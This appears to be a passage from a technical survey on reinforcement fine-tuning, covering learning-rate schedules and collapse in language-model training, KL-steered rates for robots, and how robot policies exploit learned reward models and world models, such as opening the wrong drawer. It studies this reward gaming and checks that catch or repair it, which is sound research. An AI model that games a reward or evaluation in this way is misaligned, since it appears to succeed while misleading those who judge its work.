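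*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons made supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. Researchers often choose the settings that score best on the new task, and these can cause needless forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on older ones. They also repeated the experiment with a Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, where *Retaining by Doing* had found the worst forgetting from supervised fine-tuning. With better settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy and lost essentially none of the older abilities.

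That was their only comparison with GRPO. Their main experiments used self-distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct example. Self-distillation had a consistent advantage over supervised fine-tuning on bar-exam questions, but not on chemistry or tool use. With forgetting limited to 3 points, it gained 18.5 points on the exam, compared with 7.3 for supervised fine-tuning. Learning from the model's own outputs still seems to help when a task is hard to learn at a low learning rate, though self-distillation also forgot more at high learning rates.

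At a low learning rate, a third pass through the data improved performance on the new task slightly, but the model still learned less than it did in two passes at a higher rate.

Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require testing old abilities, but neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that changes in the weights predict forgetting much less well than KL does. Testing old abilities can take fairly little work, however. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, maths and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine did on all three tasks.

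## Do learning-rate schedules contain drift and collapse?

Lowering the learning rate partway through training has stopped some language-model runs from collapsing, but there is little evidence that it contains drift. A falling rate makes the policy move less in a given number of steps, which alone may explain part of its apparent benefit.

Developers use three kinds of schedule. A fixed decay lowers the rate along a curve the developer chooses before training. A triggered decay starts only after a warning sign, such as a sudden change in response length. A KL-steered rate rises or falls after each update, depending on how far that update moved the policy.

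### Fixed decay

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on maths problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They updated only an adapter with 35 million parameters. At a constant learning rate, the reward peaked near step 200 and was almost zero by step 280. They report that a cosine schedule avoided this collapse. The schedule raised the learning rate to its peak over the first tenth of the run, then lowered it smoothly to 15 per cent of the peak by the end.

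Kazakov and Javat say that constant learning rates failed with every training method they tried, but they plot only one such run. Qwen3-8B's final accuracy also varied by up to 21.5 points between random seeds with the same settings, although a fall to near zero is much larger than that.

The cosine schedule did not prevent every failure. Final accuracy on a set of hard maths problems was 4.7 per cent with low-rank adapters of rank 128 and 2.3 per cent at rank 256, compared with 73 to 79 per cent at ranks of 64 and below. With another type of adapter, on Llama 3.1 8B, final accuracy was 0.8 per cent for one random seed and above 20 per cent for the other two.

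A decayed run also trains less than a constant run of the same length, which makes the two hard to compare. Suppose the rate falls in a straight line from η₀ to zero over N updates. Then

sum of the rates = ½·N·η₀

sum of the squared rates = ⅓·N·η₀²

Decaying the learning rate linearly to zero halves the cumulative learning rate, compared with a constant run of the same length and initial rate. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, KL from the reference is roughly proportional to the square of the cumulative learning rate, so the decayed run ends with about a quarter of the constant run's KL. If the updates point in random directions, KL depends on the sum of the squared learning rates, and the decayed run ends with about a third.

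Suppose a run collapses once its cumulative learning rate equals that of 300 updates at the initial rate η₀. With a constant rate, it collapses at update 300. With a linear decay to zero over 500 updates, the total is equivalent to only 250 updates at η₀, so the run finishes without collapsing. If the decay is spread over 800 updates instead, the run reaches the equivalent of 300 and collapses at update 400, when the rate is still half of η₀. In this example, the decay lets the shorter run finish but doesn't remove the cause of the collapse.

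Decaying the learning rate could prevent collapse, rather than just delay it, if training is stable below some rate, as Song and colleagues found with stale rollouts, and if the schedule gets below that rate in time. A developer can test this by continuing the decayed run until its learning rates, added up over all updates, well exceed the total at which the constant run failed. Kazakov and Javat's experiments pass a rough version of this test. Assuming a linear warm-up, their cosine schedule averages 57 per cent of its peak rate. Their main runs lasted 674 updates, equivalent to about 380 at the peak rate, whereas the constant run had collapsed by update 280. However, the main runs used a different set of problems from the constant run.

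The same arithmetic applies to over-optimisation. In the earlier example where the gold reward peaked at 20 nats, a run at a constant learning rate drifted steadily to 80 nats and kept 61 per cent of its peak gain. With linear decay, a run of the same length would end near the 20-nat peak, but so would the constant-rate run if it were stopped halfway. Decay doesn't rule out over-optimisation, since the learning rate was also falling in the entropy-bonus runs that over-optimised in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments.

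Some researchers recommend a constant learning rate. Kazakov and Javat cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found constant rates stable with large batches. Batch size could explain the disagreement, because larger batches average out more of the gradient noise. Kazakov and Javat used only 64 answers per update in their main experiments. They also tried larger batches, but always with the cosine schedule, so they did not test this explanation.

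Batch size alone probably doesn't explain why some runs collapse. Song and colleagues' runs were stable at a low constant learning rate with 2,048 answers per update, but a run in the next study collapsed at a higher constant rate with 1,024.

### Mismatch between sampling and training software

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a collapse that stale rollouts could not explain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems with no KL penalty. They made one update from each batch of fresh answers, so the policy that generated the answers had the same weights as the policy being trained.

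The two still gave each token a slightly different probability, because different software computed the probabilities. One program is built to generate text quickly and the other to calculate gradients. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and the two programs add in different orders.

The gradient is then slightly wrong, because it treats answers from one policy as if they came from the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1,

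size of the gradient error ≤ 2·B·Δ·T²

T is the response length in tokens, Δ is the largest total variation distance between the two programs' next-token distributions, and B limits how sensitive any token's log-probability can be to the parameters. One factor of T comes from summing errors over all tokens. The other arises because the programs may have written different text by token t, and the distance between their distributions over that text can be up to t times Δ. If responses grow from 1,000 tokens to 3,000, the bound rises ninefold.

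This is a worst case, and the error can't keep growing quadratically forever. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so once the accumulated difference reaches 1, the error can grow at most in proportion to length. If Δ is 0.001, this happens by token 1,000.

At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, validation accuracy collapsed near step 300. The mismatch, measured as the average difference between the log-probabilities the two programs gave to the same response, rose at about the same time. The gradient also grew, although its useful signal should shrink as a model masters its training problems. Zhang and colleagues infer that noise increasingly dominated the gradient.

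The timing alone can't show whether the mismatch caused the collapse or was a symptom of it. The mismatch stayed low in a run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so it depends on the learning rate and isn't a fixed property of the software. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding differences, which makes the next updates even noisier.

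They also use a standard inequality to explain why a rate that works early in training can later become too high. If the gradient is correct on average, the inequality guarantees that an update improves the expected reward on average whenever

η < 2·G² / [L·(G² + V)]

G is the size of the true gradient, V is the variance of the noise, and L is an upper bound on the curvature of the reward surface. If V grows from 9G² to 99G², the highest learning rate with this guarantee falls to a tenth of its previous value.

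The argument works less well for bias, an error that does not average out. Halving the learning rate roughly halves both the useful progress and the main effect of the bias, so their ratio hardly changes. Software mismatch causes bias as well as noise, so the lower rate probably helped partly by keeping the mismatch itself small.

### Decay after a surge in response length

Keeping the learning rate at 10⁻⁷ throughout would slow early training unnecessarily, because a higher rate is safe then. Zhang and colleagues therefore used average response length to decide when to lower the rate. In both models they trained, this length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 100.

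Their rule multiplies the step at which this surge occurs by about 1.8 to get a decay period. The learning rate stays at its initial value for one period, then halves after each period until it reaches a tenth of that value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 110, and they compared three decay periods. For each schedule, the table also gives the step at which the cumulative learning rate equals that of the constant-rate run when it collapsed.

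| Schedule for the 4B model | Step with the same cumulative rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 10⁻⁶ | 300 | Collapsed near step 300 |
| Halving every 250 steps | 350 | Collapsed later |
| Halving every 204 steps | 396 | Stable, slightly the best |
| Halving every 125 steps | About 1,160 | Stable |
| Constant 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | Mismatch stayed low |

If collapse depended only on cumulative learning rate, halving the rate every 204 steps would postpone it by about 100 steps. Stability well beyond step 396 is therefore good evidence that the decay does more than delay collapse. The schedule that halves the rate every 125 steps needs a much longer run to provide the same evidence, because its cumulative rate grows so slowly.

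For the 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came earlier, near step 90. A decay period of 160 steps worked best. With a period of 204 steps, the score on AIME24, the competition-maths test, declined. A period of 100 steps did not reduce accuracy much.

The evidence for the exact factor of 1.8 is weak. The two periods that failed were both about 2.3 times the surge step, and the four that worked were between 1.1 and 1.9 times. The experiments support starting the decay before about twice the surge step, and since decaying early did little harm, it seems sensible to err on the early side.

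Both models come from the same family and were trained on the same problems. A model that already writes long answers might never have such a surge, in which case nothing would trigger the rule.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed schedules suit reinforcement learning poorly because nobody knows in advance how long a run will stay useful. They tested whether the number of passes through the data could predict this. With the full dataset, training collapsed after about one and a half passes. With a quarter of the problems, it collapsed slightly later in steps, after at least six passes. With only 2.5 per cent of the problems, the model was still improving after 300 steps, or about 60 passes.

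This is a good argument against setting the schedule by passes through the data, but a weaker one against setting it in steps, since cutting the dataset to a quarter of its size barely changed the step at which training collapsed. A developer could run one model until it fails and then choose a fixed decay for later runs. But the 8-billion-parameter results suggest that each new model would need its own trial run, because a period that worked for the smaller model was too long for the larger one.

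Other remedies for the mismatch were less reliable. One is importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Very large ratios make the gradient noisy, so developers either cap them or discard those tokens. Capping each token's ratio at 2 prevented the collapse, but discarding tokens did not. Learning-rate decay stabilised the run that discarded tokens and improved accuracy in the run that capped ratios.

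Zhang and colleagues also replaced BF16 with FP16, which rounds less coarsely. Although the mismatch begins with rounding, training in this setup still collapsed in much the same way. The schedule with the same decay period then stabilised it.

These experiments tracked accuracy on problems outside the training set, which is a better check than training reward alone, but they did not measure KL from the initial policy. The mismatch can't replace that measurement because it compares two programs running the same weights, so it could be tiny even in a policy that has drifted far.

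### Rates steered by measured KL

In robot locomotion, developers often let the measured KL set the learning rate. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *P^3*, used this method to train a simulated humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and stepping stones with PPO. Their rule has a target KL of 0.02 nats:

- If the KL is above twice the target, divide the rate by 1.5.
- If the KL is below half the target, multiply the rate by 1.5.
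- Otherwise, leave the rate alone.

The rate always stays between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Since KL is roughly quadratic in the size of an update, changing the rate by a factor of 1.5 changes the KL by a factor of about 2.25. The acceptable KL range runs from half the target to twice the target, a factor of 4. A correction from just outside the range therefore brings the KL near the target instead of past the other end of the range.

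Yan and colleagues report that without this adjustment, some of the algorithms they compared collapsed abruptly late in training. They don't give results for those runs, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Walk With Less*, adjusted the learning rate in a similar way for four-legged robots, with a target KL of 0.01 nats. They specify the step-to-step KL, between the old policy and the current one, so the rule, like PPO's clip, does not limit the total distance from the starting policy.

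For a robot policy that outputs a Gaussian with a fixed spread, an update with a KL of 0.01 nats shifts the average action by about 0.14 standard deviations. After 1,000 such updates in independent random directions, the KL from the starting policy averages 10 nats. If all the updates point the same way, the average action moves by 141 standard deviations and the KL is 10,000 nats. The measured step-to-step KL is 0.01 nats in both cases, so the learning-rate rule responds the same way to both.

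The rule can even increase drift, because it raises the learning rate when updates become small, as may happen when the reward stops improving. It keeps raising the rate until the updates grow or the rate reaches its upper limit. If the gradient is mostly noise by then, the policy keeps drifting, whereas a fixed decay would slow it down.

A KL-steered learning rate can fall without any built-in decay. A robot policy usually becomes less random as it learns, and halving the spread of its actions quadruples the KL of any given shift in the average action, so the rule lowers the rate.

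Total drift matters when the starting policy already has useful skills, but not much in these two studies, where a robot learns to walk from a random policy that isn't worth preserving. To limit total drift, the rule would have to measure KL from the reference policy instead, and a developer would then have to decide how much drift to allow.

Adjusting the learning rate according to KL also requires an accurate KL estimate. Yan and colleagues' policies summarise what the robot senses as random variables before choosing an action. The usual KL calculation uses a single sample of these variables, and it overestimated the true value about threefold. With a target of 0.02 nats, an update with a true KL of 0.015 nats would appear to be 0.045, and the rule would cut the learning rate unnecessarily.

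Yan and colleagues replaced the single sample with a calculation over the whole distribution. Training on difficult terrain then levelled off after 7,000 rounds, whereas the single-sample version still had not levelled off after 15,000. The new calculation also corrected the probability ratios that PPO clips, so the improvement may have had little to do with the learning rate.

Controlling the size of each update also doesn't protect a policy from misleading data. To save simulation time, Affonso and colleagues replaced the last 4 of every 16 steps in a rollout with predictions from a learned model of the robot's movement. When they did this from the beginning, while the model was still inaccurate, the best reward averaged 9.2. When they kept the same KL target but introduced the predictions gradually over the first 100 rounds, it averaged 33.4, about the same as with full simulation.

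### Lower rates for pretrained robots

A robot policy can lose a skill within a few updates. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) pretrained a policy for a simulated arm with a multi-fingered hand to pick up objects and move them into a given position. They then used PPO to fine-tune it to insert pegs into holes. The policy could already position the peg, but when they fine-tuned it directly at the pretraining learning rate of 10⁻³, its success at doing so quickly dropped to zero.

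Pretraining had used a learning rate adjusted according to the KL. For fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues lowered the initial rate 100-fold, to 10⁻⁵, and decayed it linearly over a maximum of 200,000 rounds. They also tightened PPO's clip from 0.2 to 0.05. In the local approximation, KL grows with the square of the step size, so a rate 100 times lower makes the KL of each update about 10,000 times smaller.

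They tested the learning rate and the clip separately, with five random seeds for each combination. All the runs in the table had the same preparation before fine-tuning. The third column shows how many seeds reached the full insertion task at its final level of difficulty.

| Initial learning rate | Clip | Seeds reaching the final level | Success during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 46.0 |
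| 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 46.8 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.05 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.20 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

In these runs, the outcome depended on the learning rate and hardly at all on the clip. A KL penalty towards the pretrained policy did not prevent direct fine-tuning from failing at the high rate. At the low rate, where training was otherwise stable, adding a strong penalty (β = 1) reduced success to zero in all five seeds.

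The low initial learning rate probably prevented the collapse, with little help from the decay. Fine-tuning took about 3 billion simulated steps, or at most 46,000 rounds with 4,096 simulated robots each taking 16 steps per round. Over that many rounds, the rate would have fallen by less than a quarter. A linear decay starting from 10⁻³ could hardly have prevented the collapse either, because the rate would still have been almost 10⁻³ when the policy failed. The experiments did not compare the linear decay with a constant rate of 10⁻⁵.

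Lee and colleagues judged these runs by task success, which shows directly whether the policy kept its skill. They did not compare the runs by KL from the pretrained policy, so it is unclear how much drift the successful runs needed.

PPO has also improved robot policies that had just learned by imitation. Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, trained a humanoid to climb stairs and sit on chairs by copying people in videos. They first trained a policy that received target joint angles, then trained a second policy to imitate it without those angles. Further PPO training significantly improved the second policy. This result compares the policy before and after PPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate or its schedule.

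The failure in *ADEPT* appeared within a few updates, so short trial runs at several initial learning rates should be enough to rule out any that immediately destroy a pretrained skill. Short trials would have missed the language-model collapses, which took hundreds of updates to appear.

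## How do robot policies exploit learned rewards?

Robot policies exploit learned rewards by behaving in ways that look like success on camera. In the best-documented case, a robot learned to open the requested drawer more often, but also opened the wrong one more often. Other policies have exploited errors in learned simulators.

### Why judge robots from camera images?

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody usually has to label each of a physical robot's attempts by hand or write a scoring rule for each task, and such rules tend to be brittle. A vision-language model that scores a video against a written instruction could replace both the hand labels and the scoring rules.

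Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward-8B, which scores a finished attempt from 1 to 5, and used it to fine-tune a policy on a physical arm. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward-8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human | 75 | 90 |

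RoboReward-8B was the most accurate of 22 models on a benchmark of real-robot videos, but its scores were off by 0.67 points on average. Robot datasets contain few failures to learn from, so its developers created artificial ones by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with different instructions.

Robometer, another reward model, also learns from real failed attempts and from comparisons between pairs of videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found that the smaller RoboReward-4B often gave its top score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. On one physical task, training against Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward.

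A reward model's average error doesn't show which mistakes training will reinforce. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate from an image how much of a task is complete. Its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the error of about 0.27 from always answering 0.5 if the true values were evenly spread. PPO training with this reward still improved on the imitation-trained policy.

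### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tested whether a policy would exploit Robometer, a learned reward model. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and opened the upper drawer further. The researchers fine-tuned a diffusion policy with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames from each attempt.

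The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows how training changed these rates.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's true measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-object failures. The runs being compared differed only in their reward, so the learned rewards caused the extra failures. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the true signal gave similar results. With a different starting policy and drawer layout, Robometer raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while a true completion reward lowered them by 1.6.

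The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of 120 trials. This rate rose to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer and 10.0 per cent with the true signal. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the true signal.

### Which outcomes become more common?

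The exponential-tilt optimum, which multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, explains why both rates rise. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt with outcome c earns the same reward r_c. As β falls, 1/β rises, and the logarithm of that outcome's share of attempts changes at the rate

r_c − (the policy's current average reward)

An outcome therefore becomes more common as long as it scores above the current average, even if success scores higher still.

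Suppose a policy succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 15 per cent and achieves nothing in the other 65 per cent. The reward model gives 0.1 for achieving nothing. In case A it gives 0.7 for success and 0.6 for the wrong drawer, and case B swaps those two rewards.

| β | A: success (%) | A: wrong drawer (%) | B: success (%) | B: wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no training) | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
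| 0.5 | 39 | 24 | 32 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 28 | 40 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 78 | 21 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.05 | 91 | 9 | 15 | 85 |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer openings both become more common, while attempts that achieve nothing become rarer. In case A, wrong-drawer openings decline once the average reward passes 0.6. In case B, successes decline instead, so the gold reward follows the classic pattern of rising and then falling.

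Robometer's scores for the main starting policy resembled case A. It gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. For the second starting policy, it gave successes 0.63 and wrong-object failures 0.70, as in case B. Success was still rising in those runs when training ended. In the same test situations, 302 attempts that had achieved nothing before training became successes afterwards, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

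A simpler experiment reached the later stage of case B. The researchers froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences as the policy's input. In one GRPO run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

### What does an outcome compete with?

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt, so the average over all attempts is the right comparison. In the second task in *CriticHack*, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Here, however, stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often, because the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position.

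Robometer, a learned reward model, gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second of two positions, whichever cube that was. When a decoy cube of almost the same red as the target was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. Training with the true reward signal eliminated them.

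With the two cubes swapped, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero. The same happened in a third setup, which also used a blue decoy.

In the swapped setup, wrong stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so comparing them with that average would have wrongly predicted an increase. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing how the policy chooses between outcomes, which may be hard to work out for a policy with many skills.

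The rule also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Reweighting the starting policy's attempts to match the gain in Robometer's score predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer openings, but the measured rise across eight runs was 10.2 points. Reweighting can't predict behaviour that the starting policy never produced.

### Why do the usual checks miss the problem?

Developers often check whether a reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the drawer task was 0.85, which looks good. However, it was 0.914 against attempts that achieved nothing and only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, where 0.5 is chance. Wrong-object failures made up 17 per cent of all failures, so

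0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

The other usual check is whether success rises during training. It did here, because training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings. Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's later success, which is compatible with these results because a success rate doesn't measure how the remaining attempts fail.

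Whether the policy counts as over-optimised depends on the gold reward. If the gold reward counts only successes, it was still rising. If it also subtracts as much for opening the wrong drawer as it adds for a success, the increases in successes and wrong-drawer openings roughly cancel, and training barely raised the gold reward.

### What does this mean for KL limits?

The policies that exploited the learned reward ended about as far from the starting policy as the others. Average KL per decision was 2.46 nats after training with Robometer and 2.33 nats with the true signal, and the ranges across runs overlapped. Among runs from the second starting policy, those rewarded by a classifier trained on true outcomes drifted further than those rewarded by Robometer (2.45 nats against 2.15), but their wrong-object failures fell slightly.

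This similarity is partly by design, because all the runs had the same KL target for each update. Without that shared target, exploiting policies might drift more or less than others. The result still shows that policies at the same KL can behave very differently, so a KL limit cannot distinguish exploitation from useful learning.

A tighter KL limit would have reduced both the gain in success and the rise in wrong-object failures. In the Robometer runs from the second starting policy, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 when KL reached about 1 nat. By the end, at 2.15 nats, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Stopping at 1 nat would have prevented about half of the increase in wrong-object failures, but also nearly two-thirds of the increase in success. A stronger KL penalty has the same weakness, since the rule already describes the optimum with the penalty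 included.

### A check before training

*CriticHack* turns the rule into a test that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

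The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, people can label the videos. The check was right in all nine cases the researchers tried, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

The check can only find mistakes that someone has labelled and that the starting policy already makes. A policy that never opens the wrong drawer at first could still learn during training that opening it earns more reward, and the check would give no warning.

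### Can a developer repair the reward?

The researchers changed the instruction and found that Robometer did not distinguish between the drawers. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. The researchers suggest training reward models on more failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

The paper's own fix needs no new training data. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer unmoved, so the attempt gets a low reward.

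This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true signal. In the stacking setup where wrong stacks had reached 69 per cent, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help.

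Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had also moved another drawer by more than a millimetre.

The fix hides side effects instead of penalising them, so it would not discourage a robot from knocking over a glass on its way to the right drawer. It also requires a simulator that can restore and edit the scene.

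### Do reward models give consistent scores?

A reward model can also change its score when only the wording of the instruction changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 paraphrased instructions in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*. For example, a model might score a video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and the same video 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

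The rates below show how often a model gave the same video both a failing score (1 or 2) and a successful one (4 or 5) across paraphrases that switch between describing an action and describing its result.

| Model | Videos with contradictory scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 11.4 |
| RoboReward-4B | 8.6 |

Inconsistent models also chose worse attempts. The three general-purpose models had similar average errors, but when each chose the attempt it judged best out of 20, the average true score of the chosen attempts was 3.22 for Gemini, 3.74 for GPT-5.1 and 3.98 for Claude. Random choice would have averaged 3.16.

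Jeung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a penalty for giving different scores to paraphrases, which cut its rate from 20.0 to 5.7 per cent. Most of that improvement may come from training on robot scores rather than from the penalty, since RoboReward-4B, which starts from the same model, reached 8.6 per cent without it.

Inconsistent scoring across wordings of an instruction can lead to exploitation when a wording raises some attempts' scores more than others, because a failed attempt can then outscore others in its group. If the wording raises every score equally, GRPO removes the increase when it subtracts the group's average score. The policy also can't seek out higher-scoring wordings, because it can't choose how its instruction is worded.

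### How do policies exploit learned simulators?

Some developers train robot policies in a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained a VLA this way and used a vision-language model to judge its attempts, so both the simulator and the reward were learned. On a physical robot, the policy was up to twice as successful as one trained in a conventional simulator.

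A policy can learn to exploit errors in a world model. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid had to grasp and lift a box. The policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and in the world model the box then teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used the resulting data to correct the world model.

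*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that long fine-tuning in a world model could keep improving the policy's apparent performance while its real success rate fell. It also reports that prediction errors were sometimes less harmful than one might expect.

Some world models often predict success for actions that fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested models on 484 action sequences known to fail. After standard fine-tuning, a model predicted success-like results for 80 per cent of them. Training on similar confirmed failures reduced this to 38 per cent on average. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison world models often showed failed grasps as completed, which inflated success rates most for weak policies. A true rate of 10 per cent would appear as about 18 per cent, while a true rate of 90 per cent would appear as 91 per cent.

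*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Like the theorem on catastrophic Goodhart, the proof shows that such misrankings exist but does not show that training will find them.

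Drift matters more directly here than in the drawer task. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a world model learns from the actions of an earlier policy, so its predictions become less reliable as the new policy moves away from those actions. Errors also build up because the model bases each prediction on its own previous images.

One method starts some of the attempts imagined by a world model near critical moments, such as just before a grasp, so that errors have less time to accumulate. It also updates the world model once with attempts from the partly trained policy. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method with a fixed world model reached 50.9 per cent with the same amount of data from the actual environment. The newer method also used a more accurate world model, so the update may explain only part of the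 difference.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduce the reward when the imagined images look unreliable:

adjusted reward = (1 − α·H)·reward

H is a predicted unreliability score between 0 and 1, and α sets the size of the reduction. Average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7 to 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for a version of the method from Jiang and colleagues without the world-model update. They chose α separately for each group using the same results they report, which may account for some of the small advantage over that version.

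The best α was 0.3 for two of the three groups. At that value, even a completely unreliable success keeps 70 per cent of its reward. By the competing-outcomes rule, such successes will still become more common while the average reward is below that level, so the reduction slows this kind of exploitation early in training but doesn't stop it.

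## What keeps robot policies stable during reinforcement fine-tuning?

Some robot policies stay stable only with an anchor, any term that pulls the policy back towards its starting behaviour, such as a KL penalty or continued imitation of demonstrations. Others do well without one, usually because something else limits how far they can change. An anchor can also stop a policy from learning.

### How does training a robot differ from training a language model?

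Many robot policies train in simulators that measure task success directly, so the reward has few flaws to exploit, unlike the learned rewards in the previous section. These policies more often fail by losing skills they already had or by collapsing.

Robot actions are usually continuous, so they can be slightly wrong, and each action starts from wherever the last one left the robot. Language models also build on their own mistakes, but a robot that nudges a cup out of place has changed the scene, perhaps into one that none of its demonstrations included. If each of 100 decisions has a 1 per cent chance of such an error, 63 per cent of episodes contain at least one.

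Collapse is also hard to reverse when the only reward is for success. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of GRPO groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) report that policies trained with several methods that rely on learned value estimates started out fairly good, dropped quickly to zero success and never recovered.

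### How can developers measure KL for diffusion and flow policies?

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action over a series of denoising steps. Many different paths can lead to the same action, and the action's probability is the total over all of them, which is infeasible to compute. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, therefore penalise an upper bound:

KL(actions) ≤ sum, over denoising steps k, of the expected KL at step k

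Each step is Gaussian, so its KL is again the squared shift in its mean divided by twice its variance. The right side is the KL between complete denoising paths, by the same chain rule as for tokens. The final action alone gives no more information for telling the two policies apart than the whole path does, so the KL between their actions can't be larger than the KL between their paths.

The bound can be loose. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one step's output up by 1 and the next step's down by 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution of final actions is unchanged, but the bound is 1 nat. The KL figures for the drawer task in *CriticHack* are also sums over steps, so the actions may have changed less than those figures suggest.

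The bound also depends heavily on the noise settings. Ren and colleagues started from a noise schedule that ends with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, but to keep training stable they used a minimum of 0.1 when calculating probabilities. A shift of 0.01 in the mean adds 5,000 nats to the bound when the standard deviation is 0.0001, but only 0.005 nats when it is 0.1. Comparing the KL of two diffusion policies therefore makes little sense unless they use the same noise settings.

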